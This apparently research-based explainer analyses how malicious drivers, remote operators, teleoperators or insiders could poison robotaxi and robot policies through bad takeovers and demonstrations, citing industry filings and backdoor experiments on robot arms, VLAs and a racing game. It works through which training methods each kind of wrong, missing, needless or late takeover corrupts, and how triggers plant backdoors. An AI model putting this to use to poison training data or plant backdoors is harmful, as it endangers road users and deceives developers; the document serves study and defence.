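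In its California filing, Tesla says drivers in its ride service there complete classroom and behind-the-wheel training before carrying passengers. It then routinely audits them against its driving standards. These audits should catch a reckless driver but might well miss one who drives perfectly except when a certain sticker comes into view. However, an employer knows who was driving which car on which shift, so if it keeps the records together, it can trace a suspicious takeover to a driver and review that driver's other takeovers.

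Outsiders have little information about takeovers. Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis, must send the California commission data on trips and stoppages, including cases in which a car needed remote help. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that Tesla's service, which has a driver in every car, files none of this data. EVXL also writes that Tesla acknowledged relying on in-car drivers in both Austin and the Bay Area in a filing. But the filing itself describes the Austin service as autonomous and mentions only remote operators there. Reuters counts about 50 robotaxis in Austin, and its reporter saw some that still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

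Neither the advertisement nor the filing states whether hired drivers' corrections become training labels. Published research such as *DRARL* shows that robotaxi disengagements can lead to changes in a driving policy.

### Remote operators

Remote operators sit in an office and help when a car is stuck or its software can't reliably determine what to do. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they select and supervise these operators, and the replies are unusually detailed.

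Most remote operators cannot drive the car. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its specialists can only give information or advice, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. According to Waymo's letter, its agents answer questions from the car or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject their input. A few senior staff in the United States can also use a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

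Tesla gives its remote operators more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path, nudge it forward or backward and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Operators connect only when Tesla's software assigns them a car that needs help. Reuters describes something closer to constant supervision, with remote staff watching the Austin cars and ready to take control. The accounts may differ because Reuters was describing the 2025 launch, while Tesla wrote in March 2026.

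Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest figures. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Tesla discloses the locations of its two centers, Austin and Palo Alto, but not their staff numbers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote operators step in. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how much data the operators could influence.

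Remote operators are vetted much more strictly than customers. According to Tesla's California filing, its remote operators must work in the United States, hold a U.S. driver's license and complete mandatory training, and a footnote adds "extensive background checks and drug and alcohol testing". The letter to Markey specifies a license held for at least three years, a clean driving record, a criminal background check and random tests on the job. Waymo requires five years with a clean record, and gives 45% of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months. These checks screen for impairment, criminal records and bad driving, so a sober person with a clean record who planned to give harmful guidance would pass them.

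Companies are better placed to notice afterward what such a person did. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote-assistance software, and ties the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps a database of remote interactions and regularly queries it to see how each agent performs. Tesla logs every remote action. A company with records like these could give each operator a trust weight, but Tesla could not do the same for customers whose clips are anonymous. Human review is less complete, because Tesla audits only selected sessions and Waymo's quality checks use a sample.

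Motional's letter is the most direct about training. When one of its robotaxis meets an ambiguous situation, it stops, proposes a plan and asks for help. An agent in Las Vegas approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Motional says that human-reviewed path plans, combined with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data" and spread what one car learned to the whole fleet. An agent could therefore influence the driving policy by approving poor plans, without steering the car. The car's own checks should stop it from carrying out a dangerous plan, but the letter does not explain whether rejected plans can still be used for training.

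The checks themselves may also be unreliable. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American traffic rules was to blame, and its report doesn't suggest that the operator meant to mislead the car. Safety checks would be even less likely to block a plan that is merely inefficient, such as an unnecessary detour, because it isn't dangerous.

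Waymo also gets feedback from an AI critic that looks for undesirable driving, both on the road and in simulation. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the critic covers safety, traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, and examines millions of miles of real driving each week. Applying one company-wide standard to every car should leave less room for a single operator's judgment, but a mistake in that standard would affect the whole fleet.

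### Robot teleoperators and open datasets

With robots, a takeover usually becomes a training label in few steps, because the project collects corrections in order to train on them. A teleoperator also controls the whole arm. Several of the studies described earlier had ten operators or fewer, so the researchers could easily keep track of who made each correction. In the crowdsourcing that Mandlekar and colleagues had in mind, many corrections might be traceable only to an account name.

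People who contribute to open robot datasets don't need to take over a robot, because they record whole episodes themselves and upload them, and developers who have never met them can train on those episodes. LeRobot is a free software library for controlling and training inexpensive robots. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that its community dataset contains 481 separate datasets with 22,900 episodes, and that nothing guarantees the contributors' integrity. A contributor also fully controls the recorded actions, since no policy is running that might reject a command. If a developer trains on the episode by behavior cloning, every action in it becomes a label.

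In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones were enough to plant a backdoor in a small VLA. Poisoning the same share of the LeRobot collection, about 1%, would take roughly 230 episodes, or about five datasets of average size. They leave open whether the attack would still work at that scale. They made the poisoned episodes by altering existing recordings, so an attacker who did the same would not need a robot or a job at a robotics company.

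### Sabotage from inside the company

Some employees can damage a model without operating a car or robot. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to Insurance Journal (2024), both the lawsuit against an intern and the size of the claim were unusual.

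ByteDance says the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company also wanted a public apology and denied any effect on its official projects. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during ByteDance's investigation.

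According to People Matters, he allegedly inserted random delays into training, terminated sessions, reversed training steps and changed the weights of colleagues' models. He also allegedly attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault, and used what he heard to refine the sabotage. Another allegation is that he hid a backdoor in saved models, using a file format that is unsafe to load. This backdoor was a way to gain unauthorized access to a system, and did not involve training a model to misbehave when it encountered a trigger.

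The intern allegedly attacked the code, the training runs and the saved models, for which he needed access to ByteDance's internal systems, whereas a malicious driver needs only a car and uses its controls in the ordinary way. ByteDance investigated because training kept breaking down, but after a malicious takeover training would run normally, and any damage would appear only later, in how the new policy drove.

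The case is still relevant to how companies vet operators, because the alleged motive was a grievance at work, which checks of driving records and drug use would not detect. The accused insider also allegedly attended troubleshooting meetings, which suggests that an insider could adapt to what investigators were looking for. A remote operator who knew which sessions supervisors were likely to audit could do the same.

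Footage reviewers have access somewhere between the intern's and a driver's. A Tesla labeler who marked bad driving as good could corrupt training data without changing code or driving a car. None of the former labelers in the Reuters article describes anyone doing this.

The filings, letters and news reports on these companies contain no confirmed case of someone poisoning a policy through takeovers. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies disclose little about which takeovers they train on, and Tesla's customer clips normally carry no name. A successful attack might first appear as a car braking at the wrong moment after an update, which engineers could easily mistake for an ordinary software fault.

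## How can bad takeovers teach harmful behavior?

A few malicious takeovers can change what a policy does in a rare situation, even if they make up almost none of its training data. Suppose a company trains a policy on 100,000 samples, and in 25 of them, each from a separate takeover, a cyclist has fallen in the lane ahead. In 20 of these, an honest driver braked at 3 m/s², and in the other five, a malicious driver did not brake. Those five samples make up 0.005% of the dataset but a fifth of the samples with a fallen cyclist.

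The effect depends on how the policy represents actions. Behavior cloning with a squared loss learns the average. For a braking rate x the loss is

20(x − 3)² + 5x²,

which is smallest at x = 2.4, a rate that no driver used. A car traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 37.5 meters to stop at 3 m/s² and almost 47 meters at 2.4 m/s². If the cyclist is 40 meters away, the honest drivers stop in time, and the retrained car hits the cyclist at about 21 km/h.

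Other policies reproduce the spread of behavior in the data. The robot policy of Amin and colleagues uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into an action, so repeated draws vary roughly as the training actions did. Such a driving policy would brake at 3 m/s² in 80% of draws and not at all in 20%. If it used one draw for the whole maneuver, one encounter in five would end without braking. If it drew again every tenth of a second, its braking would average about 2.4 m/s² at first. But a car that has gone a second without braking is closer to the cyclist and moving faster than any honest driver's car was at that point. The nearest match in the data is then a malicious recording, so one failure to brake could lead to more.

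A policy that picks the most common action still brakes at 3 m/s² until the malicious samples outnumber the honest ones. TakeAD, the driving method of Liu and colleagues, works this way by default, choosing the most probable of 4,096 preset paths and the most probable settings for throttle, brake and steering. It then applies the stronger of two braking commands, one calculated from the path and one predicted directly. The car would fail to brake only if both commands were wrong, but one wrong command could make it brake for no reason.

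These figures apply to a network that learns about fallen cyclists separately from everything else. Real networks generalize, so honest braking for other obstacles would probably reduce the harm. Honest operators can also disagree enough to cause problems without an attacker. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 40,000 moments of human control from eight people supervising a simulated robot. Their corrections often led toward a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy that averaged the two grasps might reach neither side.

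### A wrong correction

The malicious drivers in this example exploit imitation learning's basic assumption that the human's action is worth copying. HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius all copy corrections without checking them, and RECAP labels every correction positive. All four would treat the five failures to brake as examples to copy.

Some methods also apply a correction to moments when the operator did nothing. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the operator sees a prediction of where the policy's current action will lead. If the operator takes over, training records a preference for the operator's action over the policy's at each of the next L predicted moments. With L = 10, five malicious corrections would produce 50 bad preferences along the approach to the cyclist. Honest corrections multiply too, so the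 malicious share stays at a fifth, but the bad preferences cover more of the road.

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the policy can be than the human, and the limit includes a term for wrong preference labels. That term measures whether the human would have repeated the action at the predicted moments, not whether the action was good, so a driver who consistently refused to brake would add nothing to it.

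In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) give the human's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. Suppose honest drivers brake in 20 takeovers where the policy was coasting, and malicious drivers coast in five where it was braking. Braking then has 20 labels of +1 and five of −1, for an average of 0.6, while coasting averages −0.6. The policy chooses the action with the higher value, so it still brakes. If most takeovers were malicious, the damage would spread beyond the labeled moments, because training also gives each action a value slightly below that of the best action at the next moment. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action ten steps before a moment worth +1 gets a value of about 0.90, so the actions leading up to a bad correction would get high values too.

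RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers, so it is much less vulnerable to a wrong correction. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested it in *RLIF* with simulated operators who judged well when to step in but acted badly once they did. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, an operator who scored only about 15% of a reference expert's performance still trained a policy that scored 108%, compared with 25% for HG-DAgger. RLIF penalizes the step before the takeover, so if the policy failed to brake, the penalty is correct even when the driver who takes over doesn't brake either.

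Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions. Their method gives actions taken during a takeover a bonus to encourage the robot to try them, and includes a term for imitating them. A separate reward for completing the task determines their long-term value. A bad correction would therefore probably waste some of the robot's practice without permanently setting its behavior. This protection requires a reward that reflects the harm, which is easier to provide for a robot inserting a peg than for a car on a public road. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, also treats corrections as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to operate remotely.

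### A takeover the car did not need

A malicious driver can also do harm while driving perfectly. Suppose the policy brakes correctly for the cyclist, and the driver takes over a moment later and brakes at the same rate. HG-DAgger would gain another good sample, but several other methods treat a takeover as evidence that the policy was doing something wrong. RLIF gives the correct braking a reward of −1, Expert Intervention Learning gives it a high cost, and Sirius deletes it from training along with the rest of the two seconds before the takeover.

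Good driving that nobody interrupts offers some protection against malicious takeovers. Suppose cars running the policy meet 100 fallen cyclists. In 20 cases the policy doesn't brake, and an honest driver takes over every time. In the other 80 it brakes, and malicious drivers take over in five. Counting only the penalty at the step before each takeover, RLIF's average reward is −1 for not braking and about −0.06 for braking, so braking still scores much higher. If honest drivers took over in only half of the failures, malicious drivers would have to interrupt more than 40 of the 80 good stops to make braking score lower than not braking.

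TakeAD's preference stage has less of this protection because it trains only on takeovers, and learns nothing from those in which the human did what the policy would have done. Once the policy brakes for fallen cyclists, the 20 honest takeovers have no further effect, while the five malicious ones keep training it not to brake. If not braking becomes the policy's first choice, the honest takeovers start training it to brake again. With enough training, the policy could end up near the point where it switches between braking and not braking, even though honest drivers outnumber malicious ones four to one. Liu and colleagues train this stage at a low learning rate, so the policy may not get that far. Their scripted expert also never takes over maliciously.

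In some runs, Luo and colleagues had simulated operators take over at random times instead of when the policy was about to do something worse than they would have done. With random timing, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 on turning a pen with a robotic hand, from 104 to 67 on two-legged walking and from 109 to 91 on hopping. On the walking task, the score fell only from 109 to 107 when the operator was excellent, but from 103 to 19 when the operator was poor. A malicious operator would interrupt when the policy was doing well, which should mislead training more than random timing does, but the experiments did not include one.

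Even honest takeovers don't reliably show which action was at fault. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate value function for each task and used it to score the robot's actions. The actions people interrupted scored almost the same as those they left alone. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, so the last action before a takeover, which RLIF would penalize, was often no worse than the ones before it.

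### A takeover that never comes

An operator can also mislead training by not taking over. Peng and colleagues treat the robot's driving without a takeover as matching the human's preferences, and Spencer and colleagues treat it as "good enough". Both assume that the operator is watching and would have stepped in if anything were wrong. HG-DAgger doesn't depend on this assumption because it discards the robot's own driving.

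A withheld takeover can preserve a fault the policy already has, but it can't introduce a new one. Suppose five malicious drivers do nothing while the car passes a fallen cyclist in the next lane without slowing. If the robot's own actions count as labels, with the same weight as corrections, the policy again learns to brake at 2.4 m/s². Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius use the robot's actions as labels when nobody takes over, but both methods give corrections much more weight. If each correction counts 49 times as much, as in the earlier example of Intervention Weighted Regression, the five withheld takeovers carry only 0.5% of the weight in this situation, and the policy learns to brake at 2.98 m/s². The extra weight reduces the harm from withheld takeovers but increases the harm from wrong corrections.

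In Expert Intervention Learning, the larger group of examples determines the cost of not braking. The 20 honest takeovers require this cost to be above the threshold, and the five undisturbed cases require it to be at or below the threshold. Each violation adds to the loss in proportion to its size, so moving the cost one unit below the threshold adds 20 to the loss, while moving it one unit above adds five. The cost therefore settles at the threshold, where lowering it further would violate the honest drivers' conditions.

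MILE responds more gradually because it fits a policy to how often people take over, which here is 20 of 25 cases, or 80%. In the earlier two-action example, where the operator expects the car to accelerate, this rate corresponds to a policy that brakes about 90% of the time. The five withheld takeovers would leave about a 10% chance of not braking, although MILE's imitation term, which trains the policy directly on the 20 corrections, should reduce it.

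An operator who misses a takeover while looking at a phone produces the same data as one who withholds it on purpose. Both also make the policy look better than it is if the company measures quality by the number of takeovers. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean the policy has improved, because failures may have increased at the same time.

### A takeover that comes late

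Suppose the policy should start braking 40 meters from the cyclist but doesn't, and the operator waits 1.5 seconds before braking. At 15 m/s the car is then 17.5 meters away, and stopping in time requires about 6.4 m/s². From this correction HG-DAgger learns to brake hard at 17.5 meters, but not to brake more gently at 40 meters, as the car needed to. Luo and colleagues give the similar example of a safety driver slamming on the brakes just before a collision, and argue that the policy should instead learn to avoid the situation. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

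Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the cost of lateness. In their model, the operator keeps a running total of the policy's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α:

c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α.

If drift grows by 0.1 with each step, an operator with a tolerance of 0.45 takes over on the fifth step, and one with a tolerance of 1.95 on the twentieth. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late a software expert took over. The final reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

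Methods that blame the moments just before a takeover can also fail because they assume that the mistake falls within a fixed window. Zhu and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a simulated four-lane highway with human supervisors, who often took over late. Every test run ended early in a crash or off the road, after an average of 130 distance units, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method had learned to treat driving that was already going wrong as acceptable, because nobody had taken over yet. A longer window of 30 steps did not solve this, because it contained good actions as well as bad ones.

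A malicious operator could exploit the window by taking over when there is no emergency. Suppose the car passes the fallen cyclist without slowing, and the operator brakes three seconds later on an empty road. Sirius would delete the last two seconds before the takeover, when the car was driving well. The failure to slow would remain in the data as ordinary robot driving, and the needless braking would be labeled as human driving. RLIF would penalize the harmless step just before the takeover. Reinforcement learning can pass some of that penalty back to earlier steps, but it would reach the good driving before it reached the mistake.

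In Zhu and colleagues' method, operators rate how late they took over on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to an unavoidable crash. The method then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving that did and did not lead to a takeover. On the highway, it covered 928 distance units, and 34% of runs ended early. When the team replaced the operators' ratings with less accurate ones, the distance fell to 706 and early endings rose to 58%. A malicious operator could lie about the delay, and the method assumes that anything the operator does after taking over has zero cost.

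In some driving research, software decides when to take over. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) predicts how the scene will develop and triggers a takeover when normal emergency braking could no longer prevent a collision. It also creates training targets for the moments beforehand, so the policy can learn to act earlier. Because software chooses the moment, an operator can't delay the takeover on purpose. Ren and colleagues' method, which copies drivers' corrections to earlier moments, should compensate for moderately late takeovers, but only if the driver takes over at all.

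### Harm confined to one situation

The five malicious samples matter because so few others show a fallen cyclist. Adding a million samples of ordinary highway driving would reduce their share of the dataset from 0.005% to less than 0.0005%, but the policy would still learn about this situation from the same 25 examples. Training minimizes the average loss over the whole dataset, which can be low even if the policy behaves badly in a situation this rare. This problem affects every method that learns from takeovers.

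More examples of the same situation do help. Suppose the data also contain 75 samples in which the car encountered a fallen cyclist and braked at 3 m/s² without intervention. With equal weights, the malicious share falls from 20% to 5%, and a policy that learns the average response brakes at 2.85 m/s². But if each correction counts 49 times as much as an ordinary sample, most of this benefit is lost, because the malicious share rises back to about 19% and the policy brakes at 2.43 m/s².

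Random testing is unlikely to find the problem. If one test scene in 4,000 includes a fallen cyclist, a test of 1,000 random scenes has a 22% chance of including at least one. If the policy fails to brake in a fifth of such scenes, the test has about a 5% chance of showing even one failure. A company that deliberately tests rare hazards would do much better, if those hazards include fallen cyclists.

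A backdoor is the extreme case. If the trigger never appears in honest data, the policy learns about it only from malicious samples, with no honest ones to outweigh them. In Bühler and Schutera's robot experiment, the trigger was a word in the instruction. The poisoned robot failed whenever the word appeared, but its success rate stayed at about 50% without it.

### After the next update

Retraining usually happens in rounds, and each new policy affects the data for the next one. If a poisoned policy fails obviously, honest operators will take over more often, and their corrections will begin to outweigh the malicious ones. For example, if a policy picks the most common action in its training data, and 21 malicious samples show the car not braking for a fallen cyclist while 20 honest ones show it braking, the car will never brake for fallen cyclists. Two more honest corrections would be enough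 to restore the majority at the next update, but until then the driver has to brake every time.

Milder faults may last longer because many drivers might not notice a car braking at 2.4 m/s² instead of 3 until it was almost too late, and some would not take over at all. Suppose the next round adds 20 honest corrections and no malicious ones. A policy that learns the average under HG-DAgger would then brake at 2.67 m/s². If the data also included 75 encounters in which the car braked at 2.4 m/s² and nobody intervened, and every example had equal weight, the policy would brake at only 2.5 m/s², because training on the car's own poor braking slows the recovery.

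Honest operators also intervene differently as a policy improves. Zhu and colleagues expect people to react later as they come to trust the policy, and their human supervisors sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. Liu and colleagues found that human control took up less of each episode as Sirius improved. Successful training can therefore give a persistent attacker more influence. If honest takeovers fall from 1,000 per round to 100 and malicious ones stay at five, the malicious share of new takeovers rises from 0.5% to almost 5%.

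How long old takeovers remain in the training data affects both poisoning and recovery. TakeAD's imitation stage never drops a bad takeover, although honest ones gradually outnumber it. Its preference stage uses only the latest round, so an old malicious takeover has no further direct effect, but earlier honest takeovers can't dilute a new malicious one. Sirius deletes the episodes with the fewest takeovers first, which would tend to keep malicious corrections and remove episodes in which an operator withheld a takeover.

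Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest one, which they found useful for avoiding drift. Earlier recordings stay in the dataset, so they still affect later rounds. But if the company found and deleted the malicious takeovers, the next round would start from a model that had never trained on them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues expect their bonus to lose influence as takeovers become rare. This depends on operators no longer taking over once the robot performs well. A malicious operator who kept interrupting would keep the bonus active, and the robot would keep favoring the actions that earned it.

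To tell whether a new policy has improved, a company needs to know who was in control at each moment. Gao and colleagues recommend recording both what the policy proposed and what the machine did, and marking when human control began and ended. They count a task as assisted if a human took over at any point, even if the robot finished it alone. Without such records, human help could hide a poisoned policy's failures, because the car would still stop for the cyclist whenever the driver braked.

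### What limits an attacker

Physical danger is the most direct limit on a malicious driver. To create the five samples, someone has to take control of a moving car with a cyclist lying in front of it and choose not to brake. The driver could kill the cyclist, and would risk injury and prosecution. Braking for no reason is less dangerous but can still cause a rear-end collision. Remote operators and people teleoperating robot arms face little or no physical risk themselves, although they may have fewer opportunities or much lower speed limits.

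Rare situations are also hard to find. A driver who meets a fallen cyclist once every 10,000 kilometers and drives 15,000 kilometers a year would need more than three years to collect five samples. Several people working together could do it faster. An attacker could choose a more common situation, but the training data would then contain many more honest corrections. With 200 honest samples instead of 20, the five malicious ones would reduce average braking only to 2.93 m/s², and a policy that reproduces the spread of behavior would fail to brake in about 2.4% of draws.

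Companies may also not train on every takeover. If a company randomly selects one recording in ten, there is a 59% chance that it uses none of the attacker's five. Random selection reduces honest and malicious recordings at the same rate, so the malicious share stays the same on average. In a rare situation, that share would vary a lot, because one or two malicious recordings might end up alongside only one or two honest ones.

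An outside attacker also has to guess how the company trains its policy. A needless takeover followed by perfect driving harms a policy trained with RLIF but is a good example under HG-DAgger. A wrong correction harms a policy trained with HG-DAgger, but it could help one trained with RLIF if the policy had just made a mistake, because the takeover would penalize that mistake. The attacker would learn little from the next software update without meeting the same rare situation again, and even then many other changes to the software could explain the car's behavior. An employee who knew the training method would have to guess much less.

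## What have experiments with poisoned demonstrations found?

No published experiment appears to have tested a malicious operator in a live loop of takeovers and retraining. The closest evidence comes from experiments with poisoned demonstrations, several of which found that a few bad recordings could make a robot or simulated car fail when a cue appeared but perform normally otherwise. But the researchers usually made the bad recordings by editing good ones, and an operator at the controls couldn't make all of the same changes.

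### Demonstrations designed to mislead

The experiment that most closely resembles an attack by a malicious human is in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025). The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, so it infers the reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing and then trains a policy to collect that reward, rather than copying the demonstrator's actions.

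An attacker supplies a share δ of the demonstrations and wants them to do as much harm as possible while still looking like an expert's. Write μ for the average features of a set of demonstrations, which measure how much time they spend in different kinds of places, and V for the true value of a policy. The attacker looks for the policy π_A that minimizes

V(π_A), subject to ‖μ(π_A) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

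The smaller ε is, the more closely the attacker's demonstrations must resemble the expert's on average. Alipanah compared this attacker with a random policy under the same limit to separate the effect of harmful intent from that of merely unusual data.

In the first test, called CliffWorld, the learner has ten steps to cross a small grid beside a cliff. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping off the cliff, and loses 1 for every step. When 10% of the 1,000 demonstrations were malicious, the final policy's score fell about as much as when 50% were random. Alipanah explains that malicious routes close to the edge, or over it, can make the cliff seem less dangerous than it is, so the policy takes unsafe shortcuts.

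The second test used a larger grid of four connected rooms, with 50 steps and a penalty of only three points for entering a hazardous square. Malicious demonstrations again did more harm than random ones, but the gap was smaller, and performance dropped little except at the highest values of δ and ε. Alipanah attributes this to the larger map, the milder penalty and the extra time to recover from a bad move.

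A short proof in the thesis helps to explain these results. If the learned policy exactly matches the average features of the mixed data, its value is

V = (1 − δ)·V(expert) + δ·V(π_A).

The loss is then proportional to the malicious share, so there is no share small enough to be harmless. For 10% malicious demonstrations to do as much damage as 50% random ones, they must fall five times as far below the expert's value. The formula also implies a limit on the harm. Since the true value is a weighted sum of the features, the loss can't exceed δ·ε·‖w‖, where w stands for the weights. In CliffWorld, neither kind of demonstration did much damage at small ε. As ε grew, the damage from random demonstrations leveled off, while the damage from malicious ones kept increasing. (The formula is only a rough guide, because the policy in the experiments maximizes the inferred reward and need not match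 the features.)

A person at the controls could have recorded these malicious demonstrations, since they contain only moves the grid allows. But the attacker would need to know the true reward, the expert's behavior and the effect of every action, which is unrealistic. The 10% figure also doesn't transfer directly to methods that copy corrections, such as HG-DAgger, because a wrong reward can affect the policy wherever it plans a route, while a wrong action mostly affects situations similar to the one where it was recorded.

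Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, tested a learner that copies actions. The task was a simple video game in which a spacecraft lands by firing its main, left or right engine or by doing nothing. Dasgupta started with 1,000 landings flown by trained software. In some of them, the attack replaced each action in a consecutive run with the one that would have taken the craft farthest from its real next position. With 30% of the landings altered, the median score stayed between about 265 and 275, close to the score with clean data, even when 90% of the actions in each altered landing were wrong. With 60% altered, the score fell in every case, reaching −540 in the worst.

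The total number of wrong actions doesn't explain this difference. Altering the first 90% of the actions in 30% of the landings made about 27% of all actions wrong, and the score was 275. Altering the first 30% of the actions in 60% of the landings made about 18% wrong, yet the score was −228. But most landings in the second dataset begin with wrong actions, while honest actions are the majority at every stage in the first. A policy that picks the most common action in each situation would behave this way, as in the earlier example of the fallen cyclist. Where honest recordings are plentiful, an attacker with no special cue may therefore need a very large share of the data.

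### A red square in a racing game

Having mostly honest recordings protects much less against a backdoor, because those recordings don't contain the trigger. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a policy that drives in a car-racing game. The policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel image and chooses to accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A trained program, not a human, supplied the demonstrations.

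The team painted a red square of three by three pixels in the top left corner of 5% of the frames in which the program accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and left the actions unchanged. Policies cloned from these data raced about as well as unpoisoned ones, with a mean reward of 839 compared with 841. But with the square on the screen, they chose to accelerate 96.45% of the time, compared with 30.80% for a policy trained on clean data. With a less conspicuous patch of random noise instead of the square, the figure was 80.35%.

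Ordinary test laps would not have revealed the backdoor. The reward stayed roughly stable until the team had marked 70–80% of the acceleration frames, far more than the attack needed, and collapsed when they marked all of them. Kalra and colleagues suggest that poisoning so many frames makes training unstable. A simpler explanation for the final collapse is that the training data no longer contained any acceleration without the square, so the policy did not learn to accelerate when the square was absent.

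The harm depended heavily on when the trigger appeared. In one test, the attacker could show the square in at most 100 frames. Showing it at random moments reduced the reward from 833 to 795. Showing it when the policy assigned nearly all its probability to a different action, as in a sharp bend, reduced the reward to about −4,700. A backdoor can therefore be easy to activate and still do little damage if the trigger appears on a straight road.

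A driver can't edit the pixels in a car's recordings. The nearest equivalent would be to take over only when a certain sticker is in view and braking is the right thing to do. Every correction would be good driving, but the sticker would appear alongside braking unusually often. The link between the sticker and braking would probably be weaker than in the game, where Kalra and colleagues always used the same patch in the same place, because a real sticker changes size and position and the policy can also see the real reason for braking.

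### Backdoors in real robot arms

Bühler and Schutera trained a robot arm to place a Lego brick on a black square. In each poisoned episode, they added an invented word, "!Imperio", to the instruction, replaced every action with one fixed arm position, and repeated the first camera image for the whole 15 seconds. With three such episodes beside 320 clean ones, the robot moved to the fixed position whenever it received the word, and failed in all 90 trials. With one poisoned episode, it succeeded in 6.7% of trials. It still moved roughly correctly, but usually not precisely enough to finish the task.

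However, adding the word to the instruction also lowered the unpoisoned robot's success rate, from about 50% to 27.8%. The unfamiliar word therefore accounts for a little under half of the fall from 50% to zero. The poisoning accounts for the rest, which is still a large effect given that fewer than 1% of the episodes were poisoned. A test of any trigger should therefore include an unpoisoned policy given the same trigger.

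*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger, which requires no change to the picture or the instruction. The researchers imagined the attacker as a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reposition the arm. They collected 100 recordings for each of five tasks, poisoned 10% of them, and trained five different models. The robots failed in roughly 90–98% of trials when they started from the trigger pose. When they started from the normal pose, their success rates were at most four percentage points below those of unpoisoned models. The comparison doesn't include a failure rate for unpoisoned models starting from the trigger pose, so the pose itself may account for some of the failures.

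Guo and colleagues also compared poisoned recordings that contained random movements with ones that contained the exact opposite of each correct movement. For SmolVLA, the small VLA that Bühler and Schutera used, the opposite movements caused failure in about 89–92% of triggered trials, compared with 68–76% for random ones. Random movements also reduced normal success to 69–79%, compared with about 90% for opposite ones. An attacker who makes the same mistake every time thus seems to do more harm while affecting the robot's normal performance less. This agrees with Alipanah's comparison of malicious and random demonstrations, although the learner and the task were very different.

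In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting screws by color and placing items on a tray. They modified five episodes, or 10% of the demonstrations. In each, they added a common workshop object near the edge of the work area and changed only a short stretch of the movement, so that the arm dropped what it was lifting. The trained arms made the intended mistake in 36 of 40 runs with the object present and completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without it.

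These poisoned episodes look more like malicious takeovers than the ones in the other robot experiments. The task goes well, something briefly goes wrong, and then the task continues. A teleoperator could produce the same mistake by opening the gripper, and the movement stays within the speed and force limits that an industrial arm enforces. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because each combination of arm and task had only ten runs. Ten percent is also a high share of demonstrations to poison in a factory with many operators, but a single person who records all 50 could easily reach it.

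Making a robot drop something is easier than making it carry out a different task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder attack by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. They wanted the robot to ignore its instruction whenever a particular object was in the scene, and instead pick up that object and put it on a plate. Across four VLAs and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot did this in an average of 78.2% of runs with the object present.

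However, the attacker in this experiment controls much more than the data, and no operator could carry out the attack's steps from the controls. The attacker uses the model's internals to design the object's appearance, size and position. The attacker then trains separate add-on modules on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, so that the clean ones don't weaken the effect of the poisoned ones, and merges the modules into the model.

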